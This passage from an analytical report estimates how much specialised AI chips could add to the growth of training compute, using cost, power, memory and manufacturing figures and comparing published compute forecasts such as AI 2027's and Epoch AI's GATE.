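Multiplying the three factors gives growth of 3.6-fold a year, while training compute grew 4.2-fold a year over the same period. The two figures differ because many models lack data for at least one factor. Utilisation also seems to have risen by about 10% a year, but the analysis excludes it because estimates were available for only 22 models.

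The 1.41 figure includes any gains from narrower number formats. It rises to 1.6 if the data start in 2017 instead of 2018, perhaps because tensor cores were just arriving then.

Specialised hardware mainly affects the first row. Without any improvement in chip speed, training compute would still have grown about threefold a year.

Dividing the growth in compute between higher spending and cheaper computing gives a similar answer. *Trends in AI* puts the rise in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 5/3.5 = 1.43 for cheaper computing. On a logarithmic scale, spending then accounts for 78% of the growth. But Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that costs had grown only 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Combined with the 4.2-fold growth in compute, that rate would raise the share due to cheaper computing from 22%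 to 39%.

Growth in training compute has also become less regular. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and in mid-2026 the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still xAI's 2025 run for Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI expected growth to return to the trend, "though perhaps not for long", because companies had kept building data centres while their training runs grew more slowly.

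### Converting a gain into time

A one-off gain equals this much ordinary growth:

years = ln(gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

For a tenfold gain at fivefold growth, that is 2.30/1.61 = 1.43 years. The table also shows two other growth rates:

| One-off gain | Training compute grows 5-fold a year | Training compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Effective compute grows 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
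| 1.25 times | 1.7 months | 2.9 months | 1.0 months |
| 2 times | 5.2 months | 9.1 months | 3.1 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 30 months | 10 months |
| 100 times | 34 months | 60 months | 20 months |

The middle rate is how fast the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024. The largest developers have increased their computing power faster than this by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that once they have a large share, their growth will depend on how fast total production rises. The last column combines threefold annual progress in algorithms with the fivefold growth in training compute.

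Uncertainty about the current growth rate matters less. If growth is between four- and sixfold a year, a tenfold gain equals 15 to 20 months of growth. The remaining gain from training in 4 bits instead of 8, estimated earlier at 1.2 to 1.7 times, equals one to four months.

These conversions apply only to gains beyond the existing trend. The fivefold growth already includes faster chips, so a new TPU that is 1.4 times as fast as last year's GPU adds nothing to it.

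### The rest of the run and the rest of the cluster

If matrix multiplication takes 80% of a training run's time, making it ten times faster shortens the run to 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of its former length, a speedup of 3.6 times. That equals nine or ten months of growth, compared with 17 months if the whole run were ten times faster. Infinitely fast matrix multiplication would make the run five times faster, which equals one year of growth.

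Costs work in a similar way. Cottier and colleagues find that AI chips account for 44% of what a training run costs in hardware and energy, the rest of the server for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for about 9%. If chips became ten times cheaper and the other costs stayed the same, a training run would cost 0.56 + 0.44/10 = 0.60 times as much, so each dollar would buy about 1.7 times as much computing.

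A chip that is ten times as fast for the same price saves more than one that runs at the same speed for a tenth of the price, because the company also needs fewer servers. But the network and the power supply would probably have to grow with the speed. If only the cost of chips and servers is divided by ten, the total cost falls to 0.073 + 0.26 = 0.33 of the original, which is a factor of three.

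Chips make up a slightly different share of costs in newer data centres. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers, including their chips, account for 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre. Making whole servers ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by a factor of 2.2. Fast progress can also raise costs by making owners replace equipment sooner. In Epoch AI's model, such a centre costs $8.5 billion a year, but about $13 billion if the owner has to replace the computing equipment after three years.

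A better arithmetic design affects only a small part of a chip's cost. Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the dies that do the computing made up only 13%. If those dies were free, component costs would fall by 13%, which would barely change the cost of a cluster. A better design therefore helps mainly if it lets the chip do more computation with the same memory.

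Much larger savings seem to be available from buying a specialised chip, but they come partly from the seller's margin. Epoch AI gives these figures for performance per dollar in late 2025, with the H100 as 1:

| Chip | Performance per dollar | What the price includes |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 1.8 | Nvidia's margin |
| GB300 | 2.3 | Nvidia's margin |
| Trainium2 | 4.4 | only the manufacturing partners' margin |
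| TPU v6e | 5.9 | only the manufacturing partners' margin |

The TPU v6e provides 2.5 times as much computing per dollar spent on chips as the GB300. If chips are 44% of the total cost and everything else stays the same, Google gets 1/(0.56 + 0.44/2.5) = 1.4 times as much computing per dollar overall, equivalent to a little over two months of growth. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a smaller estimate by the research firm Bernstein, which found that the same capital would buy nearly 19% more racks if chip sellers took margins of about 50%, as makers of specialised chips do. That is equivalent to about six weeks of growth.

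### Power, memory and factories

A company with enough money may still be short of electricity. According to Epoch AI's figures, for every watt the GPUs in a data centre use at full load, the rest of the server uses 0.53 watts, other computing equipment uses 0.21, and cooling and losses take 0.70. The GPUs use 41% of the total. If a new chip used a tenth of the energy per operation and everything else used as much per operation as before, the same power would support 2.44/1.54 = 1.6 times as much computing. If cooling and losses also fell in proportion to the heat, the factor would be 2.1.

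Specialised chips also depend on the same scarce parts as GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the computing dies, but only about 12% of the most advanced dies. A design that needed half the die area for the same speed would therefore save on dies, which weren't scarce. Chips like Groq's avoid the memory shortage but hold too little data to be much use for training large models.

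Increasing production takes time. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about as long to build.

Slow adoption reduces the gain further. A chip that doubles real performance per dollar but gets only a quarter of a company's budget raises the total by 25%, which is worth less than two months. Rapid growth in sales makes old hardware less of an obstacle, though. When the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5) is less than a year old. TPUs show how fast a specialised chip can spread once its design and supply chain exist. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, Google's partner, doubled the computing power of the TPUs it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

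### Training that includes a lot of inference

Specialised inference chips could become more valuable for training as companies use more reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers as well as learning from them. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that a leading company will use 60% of its training compute for post-training (everything after a model's initial training on text) in 2026 and over 90% in 2027.

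If a training run spends half its time generating answers and a specialised chip does that part five times as fast, the whole run becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.1) = 1.7 times as fast, which is worth almost four months of progress. This gain appears as higher utilisation in the formula for training compute, so a comparison of peak speeds would miss it. Progress on this kind of work has been faster than peak speeds suggest. *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of the gain may have come from GPUs, though, since they make up most of the chips sold.

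### Three scenarios for the next five years

Suppose specialised chips and GPUs start out equally fast, and GPUs go on improving by 54% a year, as Nvidia's did from 2017 to 2024. After five years GPUs are 8.7 times as fast. Specialised chips might do one of three things:

- improve at the same 54% a year
- make one jump, of either two or ten times, and then improve at 54% a year
- double in speed every year, which makes them 32 times as fast after five years

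| Specialised chips | Lead over GPUs after five years | Growth gained | After allowing for other work | After also allowing for other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One twofold jump | 2 times | 5 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| One tenfold jump | 10 times | 17 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| Doubling every year | 3.7 times | 10 months | 7 months | 3 months |

The third column converts the lead at fivefold growth a year. The fourth column is for the case where the faster chip speeds up 80% of the run. The last column is for a fixed budget, with chips making up half the cost and all other costs rising in proportion to the computing done.

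Over five years, the size of a one-time jump matters more than a higher growth rate. Chips that double every year gain only 30% a year on GPUs, so they take 2.7 years to match a twofold jump and 8.8 years to match a tenfold one. Even annual doubling changes the total fairly little. Training compute would grow 11,500-fold over five years instead of 3,100-fold, before any discount.

### When other sources of growth run out

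The gains look small because everything else is growing so fast. If companies stopped raising their spending and the length of their runs, chips would have to supply all the growth. This table compares the time needed for a thousandfold increase in training compute, assuming that speed per dollar grows as fast as speed:

| Other sources of growth | Chips improve 54% a year | Chips double every year | Time saved |
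|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as now | 4.3 years | 3.7 years | 0.6 years |
| Stop | 16 years | 10 years | 6 years |

A faster rate of chip improvement therefore saves ten times as much time if spending stops growing. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay in the series Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects spending growth to slow around the end of the decade. But he also expects the gains from specialising chips to run out at about that time, in which case they would no longer be available when they would save the most time.

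The length of training runs may stop growing sooner. It has risen about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't pay, a limit that frontier models would reach around 2027. The reason is that a company that starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. Suppose a model has to be finished by a fixed date, the run lasts L years, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. The effective compute is then proportional to

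L × e^(−gL)

because starting earlier gives more time but older technology. This is largest when L = 1/g. With chip price-performance growing 1.35-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If price-performance doubled every year, the best length would fall to 6.7 months. Faster chips would therefore shorten the best training run by about a fifth and lose part of their own gain.

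The limit on run length isn't strict, because companies can add new chips in the middle of a run. If runs did stop getting longer and nothing else made up for it, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and a tenfold hardware gain would equal 22 months of growth instead of 17.

### What published forecasts assume

Dean's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year between early 2025 and the end of 2027, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s to 100 million. It attributed a factor of 1.65 a year to chip production and 1.35 to chip efficiency.

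Efficiency here means speed per unit of chip area. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin to be six times as fast as the H100 but to have 2.4 times the area, so efficiency would rise by a factor of 2.5 over three years, or about 1.35 a year. He applied the same rate to TPUs, since their progress depends on the same manufacturing improvements. His forecast therefore assumes that specialised chips improve no faster than GPUs.

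Dean expected Rubin to reach 6,000 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but later estimates put it at about 4,000. Dean's projection of the total computing power sold each year has been more accurate. He expected it to grow about 2.2-fold between 2024 and 2026, and the measured rate is 2.5. A 50% error in the speed of one chip seems to affect the total less than how many chips companies buy.

Other forecasts don't necessarily provide an independent check. For example, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on AI 2027's compute forecast for its projections to 2031.

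Two economic models treat hardware progress as a product of research. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, calculates effective compute by multiplying software efficiency, operations per dollar and dollars spent. In this model, a specialised chip adds to effective compute only if it raises operations per dollar. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, also makes hardware and software efficiency depend on research, and adds a cost for expanding computing capacity quickly. Both models allow for diminishing returns, so a constant rate of improvement takes more and more research.

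GATE's main conclusion is not very sensitive to hardware progress. Epoch AI reports that even with modest returns to hardware and software research, the simulated economy builds up enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. This result depends on the model's assumption that enough compute and innovation can automate any task. A forecast of the exact year when most tasks are automated would be more sensitive to hardware progress.

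*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by the AI-testing organisation METR, starts from current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress. In most of its simulations, AI efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and 10,000,000-fold by 2035. That range spans four orders of magnitude, and even a tenfold hardware gain would cover only one of them.

Over five years, too, algorithms are a larger source of uncertainty than chip speed. Epoch AI's interval for algorithmic progress runs from two- to sixfold a year, which compounds to between 32-fold and about 7,800-fold over five years. The top of that range is 243 times the bottom, while specialised chips would gain a 3.7-fold lead over GPUs by doubling every year. Better evidence on algorithms and spending will therefore improve a forecast of effective compute more than a better estimate of chip speed.

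### Chips designed by AI

AI could speed up hardware progress by designing chips. Dean expected AI companies to automate the design of specialised chips in 2027, but gave this little weight because improvements keep getting harder to find and companies would use most of their automated researchers for other work. With AI-designed chips, the average chip made that year would be 2.4 times as efficient as an H100, compared with 2.2 times on the ordinary trend. That is a gain of 9%, or about three weeks of growth in training compute.

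The chips he had in mind were also for inference. His example has the die area of 60 H100s, the arithmetic speed of 100 and the memory bandwidth of 200. Per unit of area, it has 3.3 times the H100's bandwidth but only 1.7 times its arithmetic speed, less than the 2.5 times he projected for Rubin. It would help with generating answers during reinforcement learning but do little for the rest of training.

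The Full Takeoff Model and GATE allow for a bigger effect because AI gradually takes over hardware research in both. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that both models split this research into many tasks and let AI automate a growing share of them. As more compute makes AI better at the remaining tasks, hardware can improve faster, at least until diminishing returns slow its progress.

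To raise growth from 54% a year to a doubling every year, AI would have to find additional improvements worth 30% annually, which a one-off reduction in design time wouldn't provide. Manufacturing also limits how quickly a new design can be used. Factories make the computing dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, according to Epoch AI, so even a chip designed instantly would take roughly four months to reach a customer, and longer if it needed a new factory.

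If AI did raise the rate of improvement, GPU designers could use it too. Specialised chips might then gain no lead, but training compute would increase just as much. If every kind of chip doubled in speed each year, training compute after five years would be 3.7 times higher than at today's rate of improvement, before discounts, whichever kind companies bought.
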